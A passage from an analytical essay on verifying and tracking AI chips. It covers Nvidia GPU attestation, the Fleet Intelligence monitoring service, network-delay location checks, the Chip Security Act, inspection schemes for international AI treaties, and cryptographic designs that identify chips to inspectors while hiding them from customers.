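According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the token gives the GPU's model, driver version and firmware version, and records whether the measurements matched and whether the GPU's debugging functions were on. It also has a field called the ueid (Universal Entity ID). The name comes from an internet standard for such tokens, which defines a ueid as a permanent identifier for one manufactured device.

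Another field, which is optional, lists the GPU's physical connections to the switches that join GPUs together. An inspector might be able to use it to tell whether GPUs form one large cluster, which matters if an agreement limits the training of large models.

Nvidia can revoke a GPU's certificate or merely put it on hold. If the certificate is on hold, the token carries a warning.

### Who sees the identifier

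The private key should never leave the GPU. Everything else reaches at least one other party:

| | Customer who runs the check | Cloud operator | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signed measurements | Yes | If it runs its own check | If its service does the checking |
| Revocation answer | Yes | If it runs its own check | Yes |
| Result token with the ueid | Yes | If it runs its own check | If its service does the checking |
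| Where the GPU is installed | No | Yes | Not from the attestation |

The customer can therefore recognise a GPU it has rented before, and a rival could use capture-recapture to estimate how many GPUs a cloud company has, as it could with AMD's chip identifiers.

Nvidia learns the most when its own service does the checking. In its terms for the research version of its attestation services, Nvidia (2025) states that it collects the user's IP address and "device certificates that uniquely identify Customer's GPU". Nvidia also mentions the device's identity "key pair", presumably meaning the public key, since a private key that had left the chip would be worthless as evidence.

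Even when a customer does the checking locally, Nvidia can still tell which GPU it is, because a revocation request normally identifies the certificate being checked. With Intel's DCAP, by contrast, a verifier can use a revocation list from a local cache. Nvidia is also involved when a customer uses Intel's verification service for the H100 or the newer B200, because the service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and copies the claims that Nvidia sends back.

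*GPU Claims* describes no anonymous mode and no shared key like AMD's. All three versions of the result token it covers include at least one identifier for the individual GPU. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two generations after the H100's, Nvidia describes the same arrangement of on-device certificates that lead back to its root.

The token's format leaves some room for privacy. Its overall part contains a pass or fail result, the nonce, and a hash of a separate, detailed part, and only the detailed part contains the ueid. A cloud company could in principle run the check with a customer's nonce and hand over only the overall part. The customer would learn that some GPU had passed, but would have to trust that the company had checked the GPU doing the customer's work.

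### Fleet Intelligence

Attestation alone doesn't give Nvidia a list of where its GPUs are, because a GPU signs only when software requests a signature. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that requests signatures regularly. Nvidia described the service as opt-in. The GPUs' owner installs a small program, the agent, on each server to send data to an online dashboard. The agent can read a machine's state but not change it, and its source code is public.

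The service became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia intended it mainly for operators who want to spot overheating, faulty memory or idle machines. But Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* shows that the service also collects much of what a chip registry would need, including each GPU's serial number and the server's public IP address. It also records clock speeds and memory use, which are relevant to estimating how much computing a GPU has done.

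Most of this is only as reliable as the agent. The operator controls the server, and anyone who can read the agent's source code can write a version that reports a different serial number. Schneier made the same complaint about the Pentium III's unsigned serial number.

The exception is an integrity check, which runs daily or on demand. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, and a patched agent cannot produce another GPU's signature. However, Fleet Intelligence performs this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper chips, including the H100, can attest, but in this service they only report a serial number.

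The operator also decides what the service covers. Nvidia's *Usage* lists commands for enrolling and removing a server, and the agent sends nothing once a server is removed. The operator can also label each server with a "compute zone", a group of machines at one site. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the service takes this label from the agent and shows a server without one as unassigned. The label is convenient for an honest operator, but it is worthless as evidence against a smuggler because the operator chooses it.

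On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme under which "neoclouds" outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional for them. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the tool's new purpose as verifying the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

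*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the service monitored more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. That is ten times as many as in the declared data centre, but a small share of the GPUs Nvidia has sold.

Even customers outside the new rule may feel they have little choice. In November 2026, the bureau began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin quotes a server seller with a Malaysian branch who will adopt the software if promising to do so helps customers get approval. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

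### What network delay can show

An IP address is weak evidence of location because an operator can route traffic through another country. Communications delay is harder to fake. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence combines this delay with data from the servers to estimate the equipment's location. Nvidia's original announcement and its launch post don't mention delay, so the details of the method are unclear.

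Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If a verifier sends a challenge and gets the answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the verifier. Each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose that the verifier has a server in Singapore. These are the shortest round trips that straight fibre would allow:

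| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 1,980 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

An answer after 10 milliseconds rules out Bangkok and both Chinese cities. A second server can narrow the area further. If one in Bangkok gets its answer after 15 milliseconds, the chip is also within 1,500 km of Bangkok. That rules out Jakarta, which is about 2,300 km away, but not Kuala Lumpur or Singapore.

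A quick answer can prove that a chip is near a particular server, but a slow answer doesn't show that it is far away. Cables take detours, routers hold traffic up, and an operator can always add delay on purpose, so an answer after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from the building next door. An honest operator with a poor connection may therefore be unable to prove anything about its chip's location.

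Response times are also less useful near borders. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are about 25 km apart, which changes the response time by only a quarter of a millisecond, less than the ordinary variation in network traffic. This doesn't matter much if the verifier only needs to know that the chip isn't in China. But Hanoi, in Vietnam, is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a verifier with a server there would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

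The verifier also needs to know the shortest time in which a GPU model can possibly sign, because the response time includes both signing and travel. Suppose a GPU normally needs 50 milliseconds to sign and its answer arrives after 60. If the verifier counts all 60 milliseconds as travel time, it can conclude only that the GPU is within 6,000 km, which is nearly useless. Subtracting 50 milliseconds for signing would put the GPU within 1,000 km. But if an operator found a way to make the GPU sign in 30 milliseconds, the other 30 would be travel time. The GPU could then be up to 3,000 km away, and Shenzhen, at 2,600 km, would be within range.

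### Why the answering chip has to be known

Suppose a company in Singapore buys 100 GPUs and secretly ships 99 of them to China. The verifier sends 100 challenges to Singapore. If the GPUs signed with a shared key, or with group signatures on random bases, the one that stayed behind could answer every challenge. Each answer would be genuine and arrive fast enough to prove that it came from near Singapore, so the verifier would unknowingly locate the same GPU 100 times.

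With chip-unique keys, the remaining GPU can answer only the challenge meant for it. The company might forward the other 99 challenges to the GPUs in China, but the round trip would cause a detectable delay. Relabelling the GPUs would not help either, because each would still sign with its old key. EconoTimes mentions relabelled goods among the methods in five US smuggling cases.

The verifier could do this with a stable pseudonym, such as a tag on a named base, instead of the GPU's real identity, if somebody had recorded the pseudonym when the GPU left the factory. The verifier would then know that the GPU now responding from Singapore was one of the 100 sold there.

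The verifier must time the same response that the GPU signs. If it timed its connection to the agent and collected the GPU's signature separately, the delay would locate the server running the agent rather than the GPU. That server could be in Singapore and fetch the signature from a GPU in Shenzhen with no time limit.

An owner could defeat the method completely by extracting the private keys from 99 GPUs and storing the keys on one small computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly for all 99. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from server processors, so this attack is plausible, although repeating the extraction 99 times would be a lot of work for a smuggler.

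It is easier for smugglers not to answer. A buyer in China has no reason to install the agent, so the verifier will mostly detect smuggled GPUs as ones on the sales list that don't answer. A GPU may also fail to answer because it is broken, in storage, or on a network that doesn't reach the internet. Somebody then has to check in person, and Martin reports that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

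### The Chip Security Act

American legislators want such checks because chips have got past export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. Huang maintained that the company had followed the rules.

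The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to tell whether an exported AI chip has been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version sets a deadline of one year after the act becomes law and lets the department choose among several methods, including checking a chip's location by sending it signals and periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site. The act could therefore take effect without anyone measuring signal delay.

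Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so a smuggler could prepare for them. A company that knew the date could borrow GPUs for the day, and only an inspector who checked each GPU's identity against the sales list would notice.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Less than three weeks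 later, Nvidia decided to use Fleet Intelligence for export audits. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though one could still argue that they are untested against determined smugglers.

The act was close to passing in early December. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this but had not yet released the text, so the final wording of the tracking requirement was still unknown.

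Location checks wouldn't solve everything that worries the senators. In his opening statement at Huang's hearing, Scott also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those GPUs are where their owners say they are and would pass every test of identity and delay. To find out who is using them, an official would need the cloud company's customer records.

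### Kill switches and back doors

Nvidia says its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors, and it repeated this when it announced the monitoring service. This is consistent with everything Fleet Intelligence does, because the GPU signs a challenge and software that the owner installed does the reporting. But customers who read the announcement as a promise that monitoring would stay voluntary have reason to feel misled, at least if they run a neocloud outside the United States.

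Revocation is the closest thing the attestation system has to a kill switch. If Nvidia revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU could still compute, but customers who insist on a valid attestation would refuse to use it. This would hurt a cloud company that rents out confidential computing but would hardly affect a laboratory that trains models on its own GPUs.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator didn't publish evidence of a back door, but cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claims by American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The Chip Security Act, introduced two months earlier, was meant to keep chips out of China, but it also gave China a reason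 to distrust the chips it could buy legally.

A chip-unique key doesn't transmit anything by itself or give anyone control of the GPU. An owner who doesn't want to be found can block challenges from reaching the GPU. The regulator's fear is still reasonable, because it concerns firmware that Nvidia writes and outsiders can't fully examine. Publishing the agent's source code lets China check what the agent collects, but not what else the firmware can do.

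Foster's next proposal would give the regulator better grounds for concern. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and somebody would have to verify the licence before the GPU could connect. Blocking unlicensed GPUs requires identifying each GPU that tries to connect, and whoever issues the licences could cut off a GPU by withdrawing its licence.

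## What inspectors of an AI agreement need to know about each chip

American export controls are meant to keep chips out of certain countries. An agreement to limit AI would also have to cover how people use the chips, and the violator might be a government rather than a smuggler.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that the uses of AI chips a country declares are real and within the rules, and that the country has no undeclared large-scale uses in known or hidden data centres. Large-scale here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A country that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation the inspectors are worst at detecting, so good evidence about declared chips is of little use if other chips are easy to hide.

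### 6,000 chips that answer for 10,000

Suppose the owner of the declared data centre has moved 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to a secret site to train a prohibited model. An inspector sends 10,000 challenges over the network, each with its own nonce. The chips sign their responses using an unlinkable scheme, such as EPID with random bases.

The 6,000 remaining chips answer the first 6,000 challenges, and then 4,000 of them answer again. Every signature verifies because a genuine chip made it after the challenge arrived, so the owner doesn't have to forge anything or break open a chip. The inspector records 10,000 chips and can't tell from the signatures that 4,000 chips answered twice.

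The inspector could send all the challenges at once, with a deadline too short for any chip to sign twice. If a signature takes 20 milliseconds and the network adds 10, first answers arrive after 30 milliseconds and second answers after 50, so a 40-millisecond deadline would admit only the first. But an honest chip that was busy or had a slow connection would miss the deadline too. The owner could also meet the deadline by borrowing 4,000 chips of the same make from a nearby company, since unlinkable signatures don't show whose chips made them.

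It may be simpler to send people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit each data centre, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. An inspector who walks past every rack can tell whether there are 6,000 chips or 10,000 without identifying each one. Countries could start doing this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. But if a camera failed for a week, a new count of 10,000 wouldn't show whether they were the same chips as before.

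### Calling 300 chips by name

An inspector who can identify individual chips doesn't need to check all of them. Suppose the owner has diverted 100 of its 10,000 chips, and the inspector has a registry of all 10,000. The inspector picks 300 entries at random and asks to see those chips.

Each pick has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that all 300 do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has a 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, chance of picking at least one missing chip. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because the inspector doesn't pick any chip twice.) The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of missing chips:

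| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |
| 4,000 | Practically certain |

With 4,000 chips missing, a sample of six would give the inspector a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. With only ten missing, an inspector who drew a new sample of 300 every month would reach the same chance after ten visits.

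Sampling is good at detecting that a given percentage of chips is missing, but less good at detecting that a given number is. A sample of 300 from a registry of one million would also detect a 1% diversion, but that 1% would be 10,000 chips, a whole data centre's worth. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 100 of the million chips were missing, the inspector would have to call nearly 30,000.

Unlinkable attestation can't support this test, because the inspector can't challenge a particular chip. If the inspector asked for chip number 4,711, any of the 9,900 remaining chips could answer for it. All 300 challenges would produce valid signatures, however many chips were missing.

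A missing chip isn't proof of cheating. If half a percent of the chips were away for repair at any time, a sample of 300 would include, on average, one or two of them. The inspector would then ask to see those chips at the repair shop, and would need to know which chips to look for.

### Shavit's chip logs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used random sampling to check what chips had done as well as whether they were still there. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The scheme was an early attempt to design verification for AI training from the chip upwards, and much of the later work draws on it. It has four steps:

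1. At random moments, each chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
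4. For each hash, the owner has to supply a transcript of training that would have produced that snapshot. The inspectors then check whether the training broke any rules.

This could take few inspections. Suppose the declared data centre has 10,000 H100s and an agreement limits training runs to about 10^25 operations. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s, or 3.1% of the chips, could do that much computing in a year. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting 76 chips over the year, or about six a month, gives a 90% chance of finding such evidence.

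(A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run passed the limit. The calculation therefore applies to a run that continues to twice the limit.)

Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of this size. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

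These numbers hold only if the inspectors choose the chips. Shavit has them compare the serial number on each chip with the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly resold it. Without that check, the owner could set aside a few dozen chips that it never uses for prohibited work and present the same ones every month.

Shavit didn't think remote attestation would be enough against a government, because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the chip, so an inspector who examines it afterwards has a good chance of noticing. The owner could avoid letting inspectors into a data centre by removing any storage that held secrets and then taking the selected chips to a neutral site.

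The transcript was the weakest part of the scheme. Shavit had no provably secure and efficient way to tell a real transcript from a fake one, and left this as an open problem.

### A register that follows each chip

Inspectors can only sample chips that are in their directory. Shavit proposed starting the directory at the factory, since fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors would track the silicon through cutting and packaging, and if any went missing, whoever held it last would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its owner, its unique identifier would go into the directory under the owner's name. The directory would also record later sales and damage.

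*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns a similar idea into legal text. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Its rules for tracking chips are strict:

- Countries must put every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility that they have declared to the agency.
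- Within 120 days, each country must submit a register of these chips with their location, type, quantity, connections and "serial or other unique identifiers where available". It must then update the register at least every 90 days.
- A country that wants to move AI chips must give 14 days' notice, so that the agency can watch.
- The agency tracks new chips from fabrication until somebody installs them in a declared facility. If it can't monitor a factory, the factory must stop making AI chips.
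- A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction.

The rule on broken chips shows why the register needs identifiers as well as totals. Suppose an owner reports 200 chips as broken and shows the agency 200 dead chips. Without identifiers, the agency couldn't tell whether these were the registered chips or scrap the owner had bought while the registered chips still worked somewhere else.

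Identifiers would also help enforce the 16-chip threshold. An owner could split 10,000 H100s into 625 lots of 16, each too small to need declaring. The treaty forbids splitting chips for this purpose, but an inspector who found one lot would have trouble proving where it came from unless somebody had already recorded the chips' serial numbers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also contains draft treaty text for an agreement that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the chips registered under such an agreement would be replaced many times. A country could replace all its chips without changing its total, so inspectors would have to track each chip on and off the register to know that none of the old ones had gone to a secret site.

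Baker and colleagues are less insistent on a register. They would have owners declare their large clusters of chips, and say that declaring individual chips is "not strictly necessary but facilitates verification". They seem right about clusters that never change and that inspectors can watch continuously. But one of their methods for finding hidden clusters is to check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. For these checks, they suggest hard-to-fake identifiers, perhaps with video cameras as well.

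None of these registers strictly needs chips that can sign, because an inspector can read a serial number from the chip itself. But owners can relabel chips, and reading labels requires a visit, so chip-unique keys like those in Nvidia's GPUs would be more reliable. A chip can't sign while it is switched off, however, and the draft treaty requires chips to be switched off when inspectors can't tell what they are doing. Inspectors would have to identify those chips by their labels.

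In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is ready now. A chip registry and software that locates chips by signal delay are both "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. One suggestion for identifying chips is a physical unclonable function, which derives an identifier from tiny accidental differences between chips of the same design. Ansari notes that its security and feasibility need more research.

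### Adding up chip-hours

Inspectors who know where all the chips are still have to find out whether the owner has used some of them for a secret job. Compute accounting compares the work the chips could have done with the work the owner declares. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up hardly any space.

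An error of 6% in the accounts of chip use could hide a serious violation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips can work for 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the owner's declared jobs and idle time explain 6.8 million of them, leaving 400,000 unexplained. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 400,000 chip-hours at full speed would come to 1.4 × 10^24 operations, enough to break the draft treaty's limit. Real training doesn't run at full speed, but the owner could make up the difference by continuing for another month or two.

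Inspectors don't need to identify chips to measure a building's total work. Baker and colleagues propose attaching sensors that record things such as power use, and comparing the readings with what the declared jobs should have needed. The owner would also have to show that the declared jobs were real, perhaps by letting inspectors rerun random parts of them on computers that both sides trust. Power readings are imprecise, so Baker and colleagues think this approach suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared use.

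Chips could report their work more precisely if each one kept a count of its operations and signed the total on request. But with unlinkable signatures, the 6,000 chips could be used to cheat again. The inspector would ask for 10,000 monthly totals, and 4,000 of the 6,000 chips would report theirs twice. The totals would seem to cover all 10,000 chips, while the 4,000 at the secret site did another 2.9 million chip-hours of work. At full speed, that is about 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's limit.

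With a chip-unique key or a stable pseudonym, the inspector would see that both totals came from one chip.

Reliable counters don't exist yet. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread enough.

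### What each task requires

Inspectors would do many different jobs, and only some of them require a chip's identity:

| Task | What the inspector has to learn from the chip |
|---|---|
| Check that a chip is real before relying on its reports | That it is genuine |
| Check how many chips a site has | That it is different from the others |
| Measure a building's total work with external sensors | Nothing |
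| Add up the work that each chip reports | A stable pseudonym |
| Confirm that the same chips are still there at the next visit | A stable pseudonym |
| Call randomly chosen chips from a registry | Its identity, or a pseudonym that the registry contains |
| Find out who diverted a chip | Its identity, and a record of who has held it |

Tags on a named base would be enough for counting, adding up and comparing between visits, but not for tracing a diverted chip, because the inspector has to match that chip to sales records from outside the data centre.

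Identifying chips to an inspector is also less of a sacrifice than it may seem. Baker and colleagues observe that declaring who owns which chips is much less sensitive than declaring how the chips are used, which could expose an AI company's models and algorithms. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

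Perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict in some tasks but not all, although Ansari argues that they are "fundamentally in tension". An inspector may know every chip's serial number without knowing anything about the models running on the chips, and a cloud customer's privacy depends on what the customer can see rather than what the inspector can see.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

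An alternative is to make chips that block prohibited work. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024. It puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. As Ansari describes it, this processor monitors all the instructions and data that pass to and from the AI chip. It can keep records of training or block a job that breaks the rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases its secrets and may permanently disable the chip.

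Supporters of this approach argue that it would make a central registry unnecessary. If no chip will train a prohibited model, it doesn't matter much where the chips are. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a country could have a hidden data centre full of chips that lock themselves in this way and still be unable to use it for a violation. Governments also wouldn't have a list of all AI chip owners that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse.

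This argument is good if every chip has a lock that nobody can break. But older chips have no locks, and somebody has to make sure that no factory produces new chips without them. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors would first have to find the factories, and perhaps the older clusters too. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, and think one version of FlexHEG could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. The people fitting it would still have to find those chips, which a list would make easier.

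Enclosures can also fail. If an attacker found a way to open one without leaving a trace, there would be no other safeguard without a registry. If the attack did leave traces, inspectors would have to examine a random sample of enclosures to find them, which would require a list to sample from.

Some versions of the lock require a chip to get a fresh licence every few months, as in Foster's licensing proposal. These versions also require identifying individual chips, because an owner could otherwise buy one licence and copy it to 10,000 chips. The issuer would have to tie each licence to one chip, and its records would become something like a registry.

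A country may also not want chips that a foreign government can switch off. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues themselves think fully automatic checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. They suggest licences that need the approval of several governments.

### Verification without trusted chips

All this assumes the inspector can trust a chip's signed reports. An American inspector may accept an American chipmaker's certificate, but a Chinese inspector might suspect that the chipmaker would certify false reports for the US government. Security flaws are another reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies.

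Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, tries to do without chips that both sides trust. It treats any chip that a country didn't make itself as untrustworthy, even after an inspection. The evidence comes from network taps instead:

1. A simple device copies the traffic going in and out of a group of servers and computes hashes of it.
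2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching traffic inside a sealed computing facility.
4. Each side's own computers repeat the work that supposedly produced the traffic and check that they get the same result.
5. The computers release a verdict only if they agree.

In this scheme, the inspector identifies AI chips by their position in the building, and the chips don't sign anything. Guards and cameras watch who enters and which devices they touch, and the inspector knows which servers did the work because the tap is on their cable. Cankaya doesn't reject signing keys altogether, but doesn't want them to be the only defence against counterfeits.

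This is probably a better way than attestation to establish what a declared chip has done, at least between two governments that distrust each other. It is much less useful for undeclared chips. One critic of the draft replied that the two sides would still need chip tracking they both trusted, because a government working with its own companies could build a data centre unknown to the inspectors. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it outside the scope of the draft, saying the solutions were more political than technical.

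### Chips that never answer

No kind of attestation, whether anonymous or chip-identifying, can reveal a chip that its owner never connects to the inspector's network. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and hides another 4,000, all 10,000 can produce accurate attestations and the inspector will still learn nothing about the other 4,000.

If the hidden chips are on a registry and have chip-unique keys, the inspector can at least see that they haven't responded, as with smuggled GPUs on a sales list. With anonymous signatures, the inspector wouldn't know which chips hadn't responded.

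The number of hidden chips could be large. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, enough to fill the declared data centre 14 times. The group campaigns for the Chip Security Act, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious, but even a tenth as many chips would be enough for a large cluster by the standards of Baker and colleagues.

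Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites, none of which looks suspicious. Inspectors could compare the number of chips made with the number they can find. If factories have made one million chips, and inspectors have located 970,000 and watched the destruction of 10,000 more, then 20,000 are missing. Inspectors can find this shortfall by counting, but they need identifiers to work out which chips are missing and who had them last.

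This works only for chips from monitored factories. In its notes on the draft treaty, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a secret supply chain would be hard to build, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. It suggests banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay so concentrated, since China is investing heavily in its own industry.

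Chips in use before monitoring began are a more immediate problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. Nvidia's sales records could help trace them, but second-hand sales and smuggling would leave gaps.

Inspectors would have to depend mostly on people to find the rest. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose don't involve measuring chips: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The other three are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors. A government could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, for instance, but few companies know how to do that, and any of their employees might reveal it.

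Under the draft treaty, credible information of this kind could lead to a challenge inspection. If a majority of the agency's executive council approved, the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors into the site, and officials could search any vehicle that left in the meantime. If the inspectors found chips inside, they could then read the serial numbers and look up who was supposed to have the chips.

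## Designs that name the chip to inspectors and hide it from customers

Suppose the owner of the declared data centre rents its 10,000 chips to cloud customers. An inspector wants to count the chips and sometimes to identify them, but a customer only needs to know that the chip they are renting is genuine. If attestation reveals each chip's identity to everyone, as it does with Nvidia's GPUs, a rival can estimate the size of the fleet and an attacker can look for the chip a victim is using.

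Cryptographers have published most of the techniques a chip would need to identify itself to inspectors but not to customers. The designs below differ mainly in what controls an inspector's access to the chip's identity: the chip itself, a group of key-holders, an intermediary, or the owner.

### A tag for each inspection

DAA's named bases already let an inspector count chips if the inspector makes up a new name for each inspection. For customers, the chip uses random bases.

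With the toy prime 23, suppose that three chips enrolled under the issuer's base, 3, and that the name of the March inspection gives the base 6:

| | Tag at enrolment, base 3 | Tag in March, base 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with f = 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Chip with f = 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Chip with f = 9 | 18 | 16 |

The owner has moved the chip with f = 9 to a secret site. The inspector sends three challenges and gets back the tags 8, 3 and 8. One chip has answered twice, so the inspector counts two chips. In the same way, 6,000 chips can produce only 6,000 different tags, even if they answer all 10,000 challenges.

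The owner might borrow 4,000 chips from a nearby company for the day. If the inspector checks both companies that day under the same name, each borrowed chip will produce the same tag in both checks. The inspector can also keep using a name for longer, perhaps a month to add up each chip's work or a year to confirm that the same chips are still there. Camenisch observes that the choice of names allows anything from full identification to full anonymity.

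DAA lets any verifier supply a name, which would be a mistake here. Two customers who both requested tags under the name of the March inspection could find out whether they had used the same chip. A rival could also request tags under a name it made up and use them in place of chip identifiers to estimate the size of the fleet by capture-recapture.

The chip should therefore use a named base only if the request carries the inspector's signature, which the chip can check with a public key stored in its firmware. DAA doesn't include this check, so it has to be added. The chip should also accept such requests only from the operator's management software, so that a customer who obtains a copy of a signed request can't submit it to a rented chip. The disadvantage is that customers can no longer detect a stolen key by noticing that the same tag appears too often.

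The inspector can't tell from a count which chip is missing. The March tags, 8 and 3, match nothing in the issuer's records, and with numbers of realistic size nobody can convert a tag from one base to another without the chip's secret. But the issuer saw each chip's endorsement key when it recorded the enrolment tags. If it shares those records, the inspector can send a signed request that specifies the issuer's base. The answers, 12 and 2, identify two of the chips, so the missing chip is the one that enrolled with 18.

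The inspector can either count the chips anonymously or identify each one. Neither option reveals which chip served a particular customer, because the signature the customer receives uses a random base.

### Signatures that three of five states can open

Opening has been part of group signatures since 1991. *Foundations of Group Signatures* gives a construction in which each signature contains an encryption of the signer's identity and certificate, and a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted contents are correct. Opening a signature means decrypting the identity.

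ElGamal encryption, which uses the same arithmetic as DAA's tags, shows how this works. Suppose the secret opening key is 6. The public key is then 2^6, or 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. A chip with identity 12 picks a random number, say 4.

1. The chip computes 2^4 = 16 and 12 · 18^4, which leaves 2. It puts the pair (16, 2) in its signature.
2. The key-holder raises 16 to the power 6 and gets 4.
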